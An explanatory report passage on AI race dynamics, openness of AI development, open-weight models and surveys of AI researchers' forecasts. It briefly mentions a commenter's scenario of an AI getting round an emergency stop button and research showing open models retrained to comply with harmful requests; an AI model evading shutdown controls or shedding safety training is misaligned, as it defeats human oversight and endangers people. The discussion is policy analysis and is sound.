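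| Example | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity of 0.1 | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| μ of 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger. With five teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by being reckless. When capabilities are public, the top two teams also tend to be closer in capability in a larger field. But adding teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 4 and e at 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five. The risk falls because only weak teams cut safety in this case, and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

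Lower enmity between teams reduces the risk because they have less to lose if a careful rival wins, but some risk remains when teams know only their own capability. The weakest teams almost never win, so they give up almost nothing by cutting precautions, and slightly stronger teams cut theirs to stay ahead.

The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Teams that don't know where they stand can't tell whether a gamble is worthwhile. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, as does a leader that learns a rival is close. But a leader that learns it is far ahead can be careful and still expect to win, which is why full information is safer than partial information in the low-enmity row.

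Armstrong and colleagues suggested merging teams, building trust between them and favouring technologies where cutting corners gains little. They also considered encouraging teams to keep their capabilities secret, but noted that secrecy makes trust harder to build. Bostrom later considered whether openness in AI research would make a race between competitors closer.

### If luck can decide the winner

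The result about information depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, replaced this with a chance of winning that depends on the team's lead:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

They call m the decisiveness of the race. A team with a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time if m is 6, and almost always if m is 100. When m is low, a leader with a close rival gains little by cutting precautions, so close races become less dangerous. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. Knowing nothing is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

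They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each side's precautions prevent only part of the risk, so each side takes fewer. The level of safety they choose can fall by half when neither side knows its capability, e is 1, and both sides contribute equally to the risk.

A large lead may not be reassuring either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models a race over time, in which a country that is behind and only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in the same model, a larger gap increases the danger when enmity is high.

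Ignorance of a rival's strength has made past races worse. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. By the time the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. The United States had more than 1,000 by 1965.

### The race to build the atomic bomb

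Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), which he drafted for SAIRC, gives another example. In late 1942 American scientists realised that a nuclear reactor could produce radioactive poison for use against an enemy. They knew little about the German programme and feared it was years ahead, so by mid-1943 some were working out how to make such a weapon. They stopped after further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to try it.

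Ord's general rule is that news of a close rival speeds up a race and news of a distant one slows it down. Germany gave up its attempt to build the atomic bomb in 1942, and some Allied scientists might have stopped work if they had known. But if the Germans had known how serious the American programme was, they would very likely have expanded their own, so Ord doesn't conclude that more information would have slowed that race. His rule agrees with the model's rule about the gap, and it means that the average effect of information depends on how close the rivals actually are.

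Ord also doubts that a leader can keep its lead for long. Soviet spies obtained thousands of pages on the American and British atomic bomb work, and historians often estimate that this saved the Soviet Union one to two years. If ideas about AI leaked as quickly, a team that planned to build a powerful system first and make it safe afterwards would have almost no time for the safety work. Ord therefore thinks safety research has to happen while the system is being developed.

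Merging teams, one of the model's remedies, had mixed results. Britain and the United States combined their efforts, which ended any race between them, and Ord thinks the Americans would probably not have finished the bomb during the war without the merger. But the British scientists who went to Los Alamos included Klaus Fuchs, who helped the Soviets catch up by giving them detailed plans.

Despite wartime pressure, the scientists investigated the worst danger they knew of. In 1942 Edward Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to set off a reaction in the air or the oceans and burn the whole planet. The team did further calculations and decided this was impossible, but secrecy prevented any outside review. In 1954 American scientists miscalculated the power of a hydrogen bomb, which exploded with three times the expected force. Ord is therefore not convinced that the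 chance of a serious error in the earlier calculation was below 1%.

The comparison with AI has limits, as Ord says. The world was at war, governments ran the projects, and they were trying to build a weapon.

### Would rational developers race?

In a draft on arms races, which Kumar lists, Ord concluded that rational players might have good reason not to race. This appears to conflict with the model, in which perfectly rational teams do race.

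Competing teams could both gain from a binding agreement on safety. In the two-team example with public capabilities, each team starts with a 29% chance of building a working AI. If both committed in advance to taking every precaution, each would have a 50% chance. Without enforcement, however, a team that later found itself slightly behind could win by breaking the agreement.

An enmity of 1 is also hard to justify if the disaster is human extinction. A rational team's enmity should be well below 1, because a company or country would usually be better off losing to a careful rival than if everyone died. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

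Repeated contact gives rivals another way to avoid a dangerous race. The model covers a single race with one decision, while AI companies have released one system after another and can see how their rivals behave. In *The IAEA Solution*, a country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Countries can sometimes keep such a pact without outside enforcement. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh found that two firms may race indefinitely if the shared risk is low, but not if it is high. This is close to Ord's conclusion. They also found that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace, which again suggests that secrecy can be dangerous.

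*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which teams choose, over many rounds, between safe development and faster, unsafe development. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had 338 people play a similar game in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and earned more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

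Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that cautious people would play more safely, but neither prediction held. When they then looked for other patterns, they found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also took more risks, though this result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. It fits the model, where the weaker team is more reckless. But each player risked only their own winnings, whereas a disaster in the model leaves every team with nothing, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would take risks as readily if everyone could lose.

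Readers on LessWrong raised two further objections in *AI arms race*. One was that the model has no government regulator. A regulator that could enforce a minimum safety level of 0.9 would keep the risk at or below 10% whoever won, though it would need a reliable way to measure safety. The other was that a system may have to be safe in some respects to work at all. Dafoe's slides list this as one possibility; another is that safety adds 10% to 1,000% to the cost of development. In the model, cheaper precautions have the same effect as a higher μ, so the danger depends heavily on the cost of safety, which nobody knew.

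Other critics worry that talk of a race may undermine cooperation on responsible AI. Fernández Domingos and Han cite a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh among works that make this argument. A government that believes a rival is racing has the same reason to hurry even if it is wrong, as the American missile programme showed.

### Promises that depend on competitors

In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote in the earlier policy already let Anthropic relax its protections if competitors didn't match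 them. They think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a dangerous model, and worry that other companies will use it as an excuse. On balance, though, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

The July 2026 version of the policy comes close to the 2013 model's rule for a leader. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably powerful AI model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' protections if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a similar case. It expects that it often won't know enough about competitors to tell whether either promise applies. Under the policy, ignorance about rivals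 would remove a reason for caution, the opposite of its effect in the 2013 model.

In September 2026 the four biggest AI developers endorsed slower development, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Days later, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) described proposals that relied on the companies acting together and, to some extent, on government regulation. At the end of the month, six American companies signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). If the auditors share what they find, each company will have a better idea of whether its competitors are taking the precautions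 it is being asked to take.

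## Is open AI development safer, and what should policy aim for?

An AI developer can publish its algorithms, code or plans as well as its auditors' findings. OpenAI, which started as a research laboratory in December 2015, included openness in its name. Elon Musk, one of its founders, said the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom considered whether this was right in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He finished the paper in April 2016, after comments from the three founders of DeepMind, a rival of OpenAI. He knew of no earlier academic work directly on the question.

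By "openness" Bostrom usually meant publishing scientific ideas and source code as soon as practicable. Google, Facebook and other large companies already did a good deal of this. A laboratory could go further and let outsiders listen to its meetings through webcams and microphones, or it could keep its code secret and publish only its plans. Bostrom reached a different verdict on each kind of openness:

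| What a developer shares | Bostrom's verdict |
|---|---|
| Scientific ideas, algorithms and source code | Good in the near term, but may make the last stage of a race more dangerous |
| Data | Much the same, though some data sets raise privacy problems and many are useful for only one application |
| Safety methods and analysis of risks | Clearly good, if this doesn't reveal too much else |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed, because it helps society prepare but may intensify a race |
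| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good, because it builds trust and helps projects whose aims appeal to many people |

### Why openness looks good in the near term

One company's use of an algorithm doesn't stop others from using it, so publishing it spreads the benefits at almost no cost. Over a longer period, openness might slow progress, because a firm earns less from discoveries it can't keep to itself. But firms would still have reasons to do research. A mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore can profit from its own deposits even if its rivals copy the method. AI laboratories that let their staff publish also find it easier to hire good researchers, who want to build a reputation.

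Bostrom thought a single laboratory that chose to be more open would probably speed up AI research, but he couldn't predict whether a law or custom that pushed every developer towards openness would speed it up or slow it down. He thought faster progress would do more good than harm in the near term. Driverless cars, for example, might prevent many of the 1.2 million road deaths each year. Nobody was calling for open-source autonomous weapons, but a laboratory can't share basic research for peaceful uses alone, because a better learning algorithm is useful for both cars and weapons.

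### Six months of safety work

Bostrom was concerned with two long-term problems. One is the control problem. The other, which he called the political problem, is how to get the people who control very powerful AI to use it for the common good.

Openness might bring superintelligent AI sooner, which would leave less time to prepare. Safety research would probably gain less from openness than other AI research, because safety researchers already shared most of their work. On the other hand, superintelligent AI might protect people from other existential risks, such as engineered diseases. It might also greatly extend human life, and because almost 1% of the people now alive die each year, earlier arrival could let more of them benefit. Bostrom gave these considerations little weight, because he expected slightly more openness to have only a modest effect on when superintelligent AI arrives.

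He was more worried that openness would make the race closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them will be near the front. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test once the rest of the system works. A developer with a year's lead could add it and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would fall behind a rival that might be less careful. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

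FHI's race model gives a similar result for a leader with a close rival, and Brundage's unfinished model of openness might have tested the argument further. The argument is strongest if some safety work has to wait until the system is nearly complete. A narrow lead matters less if developers can do most of the safety work while building the system, as Ord recommended.

### Singletons and multipolar outcomes

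Bostrom agreed with OpenAI's founders that openness makes it harder for one small group to take all the benefits of AI. He was less sure who would gain influence instead. If progress is limited by computing power, openness favours governments and rich companies, which can buy more of it. If only one last idea is missing, openness helps small groups, because they can build on others' work.

He illustrated the second case with a deliberately simple model. A team of n researchers needs k key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate r per year. The team's chance of having all of them after y years is:

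(1 − e^(−r·n·y))^k

As a made-up example, suppose r is 0.01, y is 10 years, and a project needs three ideas. If the researchers have to find all three themselves, a lone researcher has a 0.09% chance of success and a team of ten has a 25% chance, nearly 300 times as high. If others have already published two of the ideas, the chances are 9.5% and 63%, so the team is less than seven times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher.

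Openness also affects whether the world ends up with one dominant power or several. Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making body at the highest level, which could be a dictatorship or a democratic world government. In a multipolar outcome, several independent powers remain, and nobody can make them settle their disputes.

Openness makes a singleton less likely, and Bostrom thought this might be catastrophic. Suppose a future technology makes it cheap to engineer a microbe that ruins the natural environment, while protection against it is extremely expensive. The more independent groups have this technology, the more likely one of them is to release the microbe, perhaps by accident or in a war. A singleton could prevent this. Bostrom also worried about digital workers, meaning software minds that do paid work. Their owners would have an incentive to keep copying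 them until another copy earned only enough to cover its electricity and hardware. A country that passed laws to protect these workers might lose the business to a country without such laws.

One reply is that a world with many AI systems would be safer, because the others could restrain any system that went wrong. Bostrom doubted this. Competition among modern humans did little to help the other human species that once shared the planet. AI systems that different companies build from the same public code may share a flaw. A balance of power may also not last. Without a state strong enough to enforce the law on AI systems, people might have to hope that a strong ally would protect them, as the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe did.

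These are good reasons to fear a multipolar world, but they don't show that a singleton would be better. A permanent world dictatorship might be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. Openness makes both a benevolent singleton and a permanent tyranny less likely, so its overall effect depends on which would be more likely without it. Bostrom judged that the political effects of a closer race would probably increase existential risk, but he didn't estimate how likely a singleton was to be benevolent.

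### Outsiders who look for faults

The best safety argument for openness is that outsiders can find problems the developer has missed. A company soon finds out if its system performs badly, but it can more easily fool itself about whether the system is safe. Outside experts are less likely to share its optimism. They may also care more about safety than about making the system more powerful, because safety benefits everyone while more power mainly benefits the company.

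Bostrom thought openness might also reduce the pressure to rush. If developers commit early to sharing what they build, their rivals will have less to lose by coming second. The commitment has to be hard to break, though, which conflicts with his suggestion that a laboratory might start open and close before the dangerous stage. OpenAI's later history illustrates the difficulty. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the open-weight models OpenAI released in 2025 were its first since 2019.

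Bostrom's conclusions were tentative. He favoured partial openness, which would let outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals. He thought openness about code and science might increase existential risk if it continued until superintelligence arrived. It mattered less in 2016, because anything laboratories published then would probably have spread anyway by the time it became dangerous. He conceded that people who care mainly about those now alive have more reason to welcome a close race, because it would spread the benefits more widely. Most people would gain far more from getting a small share of an enormous fortune than from turning that share into a large one.

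Much of the disagreement is about how suddenly AI will improve. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Scott Alexander argued that OpenAI's approach makes most sense if progress is gradual, because the main worry would then be who controls the machines. It makes less sense in a "hard takeoff", the sudden rise in machine intelligence that Bostrom feared. But Bostrom's microbe example doesn't depend on a hard takeoff, since a dangerous technology could also spread slowly.

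*OpenAI makes humanity less safe* applied Bostrom's point about competition to OpenAI. It argued that OpenAI had given DeepMind a credible close competitor, and that OpenAI's published results would help create more competitors, some of them less committed to safety.

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, rejected both complete openness and complete secrecy. She thought papers and data were less dangerous to share than code, because it is hard to rebuild a system from a paper. She also suggested that developers might publish the code that defines a system's goal but not the code that makes the system good at achieving it. The public could then check the goal. Publishing the goal code works best if a person can read the goal in it. It would reveal much less about a modern language model, which gets much of its behaviour from examples and from a learned model of what people prefer.

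### What is different about superintelligence?

In December 2016, Bostrom wrote a second paper on AI strategy, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, with Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn. To work out how to judge policies in general, they asked what would be distinctive about the arrival of superintelligent machines, and which qualities, or "desiderata", would therefore matter more than usual in a policy. They meant the list for companies, investors and charities as well as governments.

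*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, a later revision of the paper, calls its method a "vector field approach". A vector field is like a map covered in arrows. People start from different places on the map because they disagree about politics, and the arrows show which way each of them should move if superintelligence is coming. For example, someone who now gives economic equality a weight of X should give it a new weight, f(X). The method is useful only if the arrows form a pattern, because if each ideology needed its own answer, f would be just a long list. The paper assumes, without arguing for it, that superintelligence might arrive this century.

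They grouped the desiderata under four headings. **Efficiency** is about making the total benefits as large as possible:

- Progress should be quick, because superintelligent AI might extend human life so far that people's survival would depend on whether it arrived in time.
- Developers need safety methods that don't cost much or cause long delays, and conditions that encourage them to be careful.
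- The world should be able to take drastic action if that is the only way to avoid a catastrophe. If somebody invented a doomsday device that was cheap to build, this might require a singleton or intensive global surveillance.
- Institutions should remain stable. Countries often take years to negotiate a treaty, and by then the technology might have changed completely.

**Allocation** is about who gets the benefits. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk of extinction, so it is fair that she should share the gains. The paper also calls for continuity, so that people don't suddenly lose their wealth and influence, and so that a few don't end up with everything. For instance, if machines replaced most workers, income would shift from workers to the smaller group of people who own capital.

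Their other aim under this heading is "epsilon-magnanimity", which means making sure that powerful people are at least slightly generous. Bostrom and colleagues calculated that 5% of world output could give everyone $40,000 a year if output were 50 to 75 times its 2017 level. Output would have to double about six times, which would take about two centuries at the pace of the past hundred years but might take much less time with superintelligent AI. In a world that rich, the difference between a wealthy state giving nothing and giving 0.1% of its income would matter far more than the difference between giving 0.1% and 10%.

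**Population** covers the creation of digital minds. Developers may run huge numbers of agents while training a system, and nobody knows how sophisticated an agent must be before it can suffer. A suffering agent would have no face or voice to show distress. A policy should therefore prevent the mistreatment of sentient software, which the paper calls "mind crime". It should also control copying. If digital minds could vote, a candidate's supporters might copy themselves before an election. A democracy would then have to deny some of them equal votes, restrict copying or let the rich buy elections. One way to deny equal votes would be to split a voter's single vote between the original and the copy.

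The last heading, **process**, is about how people make decisions. In 2016 it was called "Mode" and had only one entry, "Responsibility and wisdom", according to a reader's summary, *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*. The revised version has three:

- Decision-makers should be wise and understand the technology. A leader who can't follow a technical argument has no good way to choose between experts who disagree.
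- They should be able to act quickly or else slow the technology down.
- They should be ready to rethink familiar principles. For example, consent means little if a machine can persuade almost anyone of almost anything, so a contract might count only if the person had an AI adviser.

### How neutral are these aims?

The method is meant to produce advice that people with different politics can accept. That is plausible for safety, since almost everyone wants to avoid being killed by AI, but continuity mostly benefits people who are already well off. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that if everyone swapped places at random, the poor could expect to gain. They reply that people who favour redistribution usually want to reduce inequality, and that having a few of the poor change places with the rich would do little to achieve this. The reply is fair, but someone who thinks the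 present distribution is deeply unjust may still prefer a risky upheaval to a stable world with the same people in charge.

The summarizer also thought that the points about allocation and process would apply to any technological revolution, including the industrial one. Bostrom and colleagues required only that AI make a problem unusually severe, not that the problem be unique to AI. Still, if many of the listed problems come from rapid change in general, policymakers could learn a good deal about them from history without waiting for a theory of superintelligence.

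A more serious difficulty is that the aims conflict, and the paper doesn't explain how to choose between them. A government with the power to impose global surveillance in an emergency could also use that power to stay in office, which would threaten the fair distribution of influence. Bostrom and colleagues recommend drastic measures only if the alternative is a catastrophe, but somebody has to decide when that is the case, and must already have the power to impose them.

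A commenter on the summary doubted that governments could help at all. He imagined an inspector checking that every AI project had an emergency stop button, using a checklist written by someone who never considered that an AI might get round it. His example supports the call by Bostrom and colleagues for technical understanding, but it also shows that a list of aims is far from a working policy. They said that developing concrete proposals would take further research.

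### Weights that anyone can download

The openness debate is now mostly about a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on suitable hardware and modify it. Bostrom's 2016 paper didn't treat weights separately from code, but a rival that obtains the weights avoids the training it would have to pay for if it had only the code. The rival may still be unable to build a better model unless the developer has also published the training code and data.

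Closed models are still ahead of open-weight ones, but not by much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, put their lead at less than a year on prominent tests. Hedlin (2026) reports in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that in July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking ability. If a company with a lead like that stopped for Bostrom's six months of safety work, it could lose most or all of that lead. The small gap doesn't prove that openness made the race close, since developers also read one another's papers and hire one another's staff.

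Critics of open weights now worry at least as much about misuse. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, explains that Anthropic screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons, and can shut down a user's account. A developer can do neither once people have downloaded a model. Researchers have also found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that developers cannot undo the release of an open-weight model.

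The arguments for open models resemble those in Bostrom's paper. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists several benefits of releasing weights, including outside scrutiny, safety research, wider use and the spread of power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told *MIT Technology Review* that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that keeping some models closed might hold back science, and that nobody yet knows how much extra risk open models pose.

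One way to weigh these arguments is to ask how much danger a release would add to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this added danger "marginal risk" and notes that if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release may pass this test even as the models become far more dangerous over time.

The dispute became heated in the summer of 2026, when US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies signed a letter in support of open weights. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) denied that Anthropic, which he runs, had ever advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than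 the United States, whether or not it released the weights. In September, however, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major risk of cyberattacks. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more open models. Both men have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips that run open ones.

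A ban in one country would leave the weights available elsewhere. Hedlin therefore wants the United States to develop safer open models rather than leave open development to China. China's policy may also change. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that President Xi Jinping called in July for both open source and "security and controllability", and concludes that the government hasn't decided how to balance them.

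*Beyond the Binary* argues against a single rule for all open models, because even the ten most downloaded differ widely in what they can do. It proposes that developers show a powerful model is safe before releasing it. This is close to Bostrom's view that the right amount of openness depends on what a developer shares and when. His partial openness would let outside researchers examine a closed model without giving everyone a copy. But the developer could withdraw access from a researcher whose findings it disliked, which it can't do once the weights are public.

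## What did AI researchers expect when FHI surveyed them?

Bostrom's advice on openness and his case for starting safety research early both depend partly on how soon AI becomes very powerful. Nobody could measure this, so FHI's researchers asked people who worked in the field. They first did so at the Winter Intelligence Conference in 2011, where 35 people filled in a paper questionnaire. The median date they gave for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2050.

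### The survey behind *Superintelligence*

While Bostrom was writing his book, he and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran a larger survey. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as a machine that could do most jobs no worse than an ordinary person. In 2012 and 2013 they put their questions to about 550 people in four groups, and received 170 replies:

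| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Average probability that HLMI leads to existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| People at two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |

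The overall median was 2040, although three of the four groups had medians eight to ten years later. The overall figure is early because 72 of the 170 replies came from people from the Oxford conferences, who were committed to building general AI. The most-cited researchers are a better guide to mainstream opinion, but only 29 of them answered.

People who thought the subject confused were also less likely to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, refused and called the questionnaire "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then wrote personally to 28 people who had not replied. Three answered. Their dates didn't suggest that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but three answers are too few to be sure. Müller and Bostrom said they wanted to gauge opinion, not to produce well-founded predictions. Bostrom thought the respondents had given too little probability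 to later dates.

### Etzioni's poll and the reply

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat. He criticised Bostrom for relying on surveys and offered one of his own. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that the main American association for AI researchers sent one question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who have long records in the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never".

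Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts were worried. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell objected that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was worried. They compared dismissing a danger because it is decades away to dismissing climate change, and pointed out that Bostrom's argument in the book doesn't depend on an early date. Müller and Bostrom had asked about harm, and more than half of the most-cited researchers who replied saw at least a 15% chance that HLMI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

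The main objection is right, since a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive doesn't measure how dangerous it will be. But Dafoe and Russell went too far in calling the two surveys "entirely consistent". A quarter of Etzioni's respondents said superintelligence would never come, while only 4% of Müller and Bostrom's said HLMI would never reach a 50% chance of existing. Superintelligence is harder to achieve than HLMI, which may explain some of the gap, but Etzioni may also have reached sceptics whom the Oxford survey missed. The "more than half" of the most-cited respondents also amounted to only about 15 people.

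Etzioni replied in November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but still argued that scientists should use data to judge claims about AI risk.

### Asking the people who build learning systems

By then a much larger survey was already complete. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, in 2015. In May and June 2016, 352 of them (21%) replied. Katja Grace, Dafoe and Owain Evans did the work partly for FHI, with John Salvatier of the research group AI Impacts and Baobao Zhang of Yale.

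The invitation offered payment but didn't mention the subject, so that people with strong views on AI risk would have no special reason to accept. The questionnaire took about 12 minutes, and each person got a random selection of the questions.

Grace and colleagues also made the definition of HLMI stricter, requiring that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording, in which respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, not what people would choose to adopt.

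Half the respondents said how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half said how likely it was within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person therefore supplied three points on a curve that shows how their probability rises with time. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each set of three points and averaged the curves:

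F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

Here F₁(t) is the first person's probability that HLMI will exist within t years, and N is the number of people. For example, if three researchers put the chance of HLMI within 45 years at 90%, 50% and 10%, the combined forecast is 50%. Two researchers who said 95% and 5% would produce the same forecast, although neither thinks the odds are even.

### Forty-five years, or 122

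The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 45 years, or by 2061, and a 10% chance within nine years. Other respondents estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this "full automation of labor" within 122 years.

Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who took it in North America. Many of those who studied in Asia had since moved to other continents. Neither seniority nor citation count predicted the answers. Grace and colleagues didn't explain the regional gap, but it means that the 45-year figure depends on where the researchers who publish at these conferences studied.

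On the fast rise in machine intelligence that Bostrom feared, the median respondent saw a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at everything within two years of HLMI. These were the median probabilities for HLMI's long-run effect on humanity:

| Effect | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% |
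| Extremely bad, for example human extinction | 5% |

A one-in-twenty chance of something like extinction is a remarkable estimate from people who were helping to build the technology. Grace warned, however, that it might reflect a poor grasp of small probabilities. Later research by others gives good reason to take the warning seriously, since college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on whether the question included examples of other unlikely events.

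Respondents also read a short argument by Russell, much like Bostrom's, about machines with badly specified goals. Seventy per cent called this at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought it less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI. Many apparently accepted that the problem mattered but not Bostrom's case for starting early.

48% of respondents wanted society to give safety research in general a higher priority, and 12% wanted a lower one. The survey's definition of this research included making algorithms easier to understand and policy work on spreading AI's benefits, so respondents who favored a higher priority weren't necessarily worried about extinction.

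Grace recalls in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the paper was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017.

### What the wording did to the answers

If machines can do every task, they can do every job. Full automation should therefore become possible no later than HLMI, yet the respondents put it 77 years later. The unadjusted medians that AI Impacts published show how large the effect was:

| What machines could do | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
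|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 40 | 10% |
| The job of an AI researcher | 50 | 1% |
| Every job | 90 | 0.01% |
| The job of a truck driver | 10 | 75% |

Respondents asked about all tasks at once gave a probability of success within 20 years that was a thousand times higher than the one given by respondents asked about all jobs. They also expected machines to master all tasks sooner than other respondents expected them to master AI research alone. Respondents asked about all jobs had first estimated dates for four particular occupations and named one that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may have reminded them of difficulties that are easy to miss in the abstract definition, or naming a job that would be automated late may have led them to give a later date for all jobs.

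Forecasts also depended on whether the survey asked for years or probabilities. Researchers who gave years put a 50% chance on HLMI arriving within 40 years, but those who gave probabilities put the chance at only 30%. Grace and colleagues averaged the two versions because nobody knew which was more accurate. For the automation of truck driving, researchers gave an even chance within ten years in both versions. Their opinions seem to have been fairly stable about a specific, fairly near development, and much less stable about machines that could do everything.

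The survey is therefore good evidence that most researchers thought HLMI possible within a lifetime and disagreed widely about when, but it is poor evidence for 2061 in particular, because the answers to the other question gave 2138. The respondents did not realise how far apart they were, as more than half thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date.

### The people who did not reply

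Almost four in five of the invited researchers never answered. The share of the whole group that wanted more safety research could therefore be anywhere from 10%, if none of the non-respondents wanted it, to 89%, if all of them did. Either extreme is unlikely, and Grace and colleagues checked for smaller differences by comparing respondents with a random sample of non-respondents. The non-respondents had been in the field longer (11.1 years on average, against 8.6) and had more citations. These differences probably had little effect on the forecasts, since neither trait predicted a person's date for HLMI.

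The comparison can't detect a difference in interest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may attract too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Such people would tend to give early dates. Grace and colleagues could at least check their result against a survey the computer scientist Toby Walsh ran in 2017 with a broader range of experts. Walsh's median dates for almost the same question were 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists, close to the 2057 Grace and colleagues got when they asked it in the same form.

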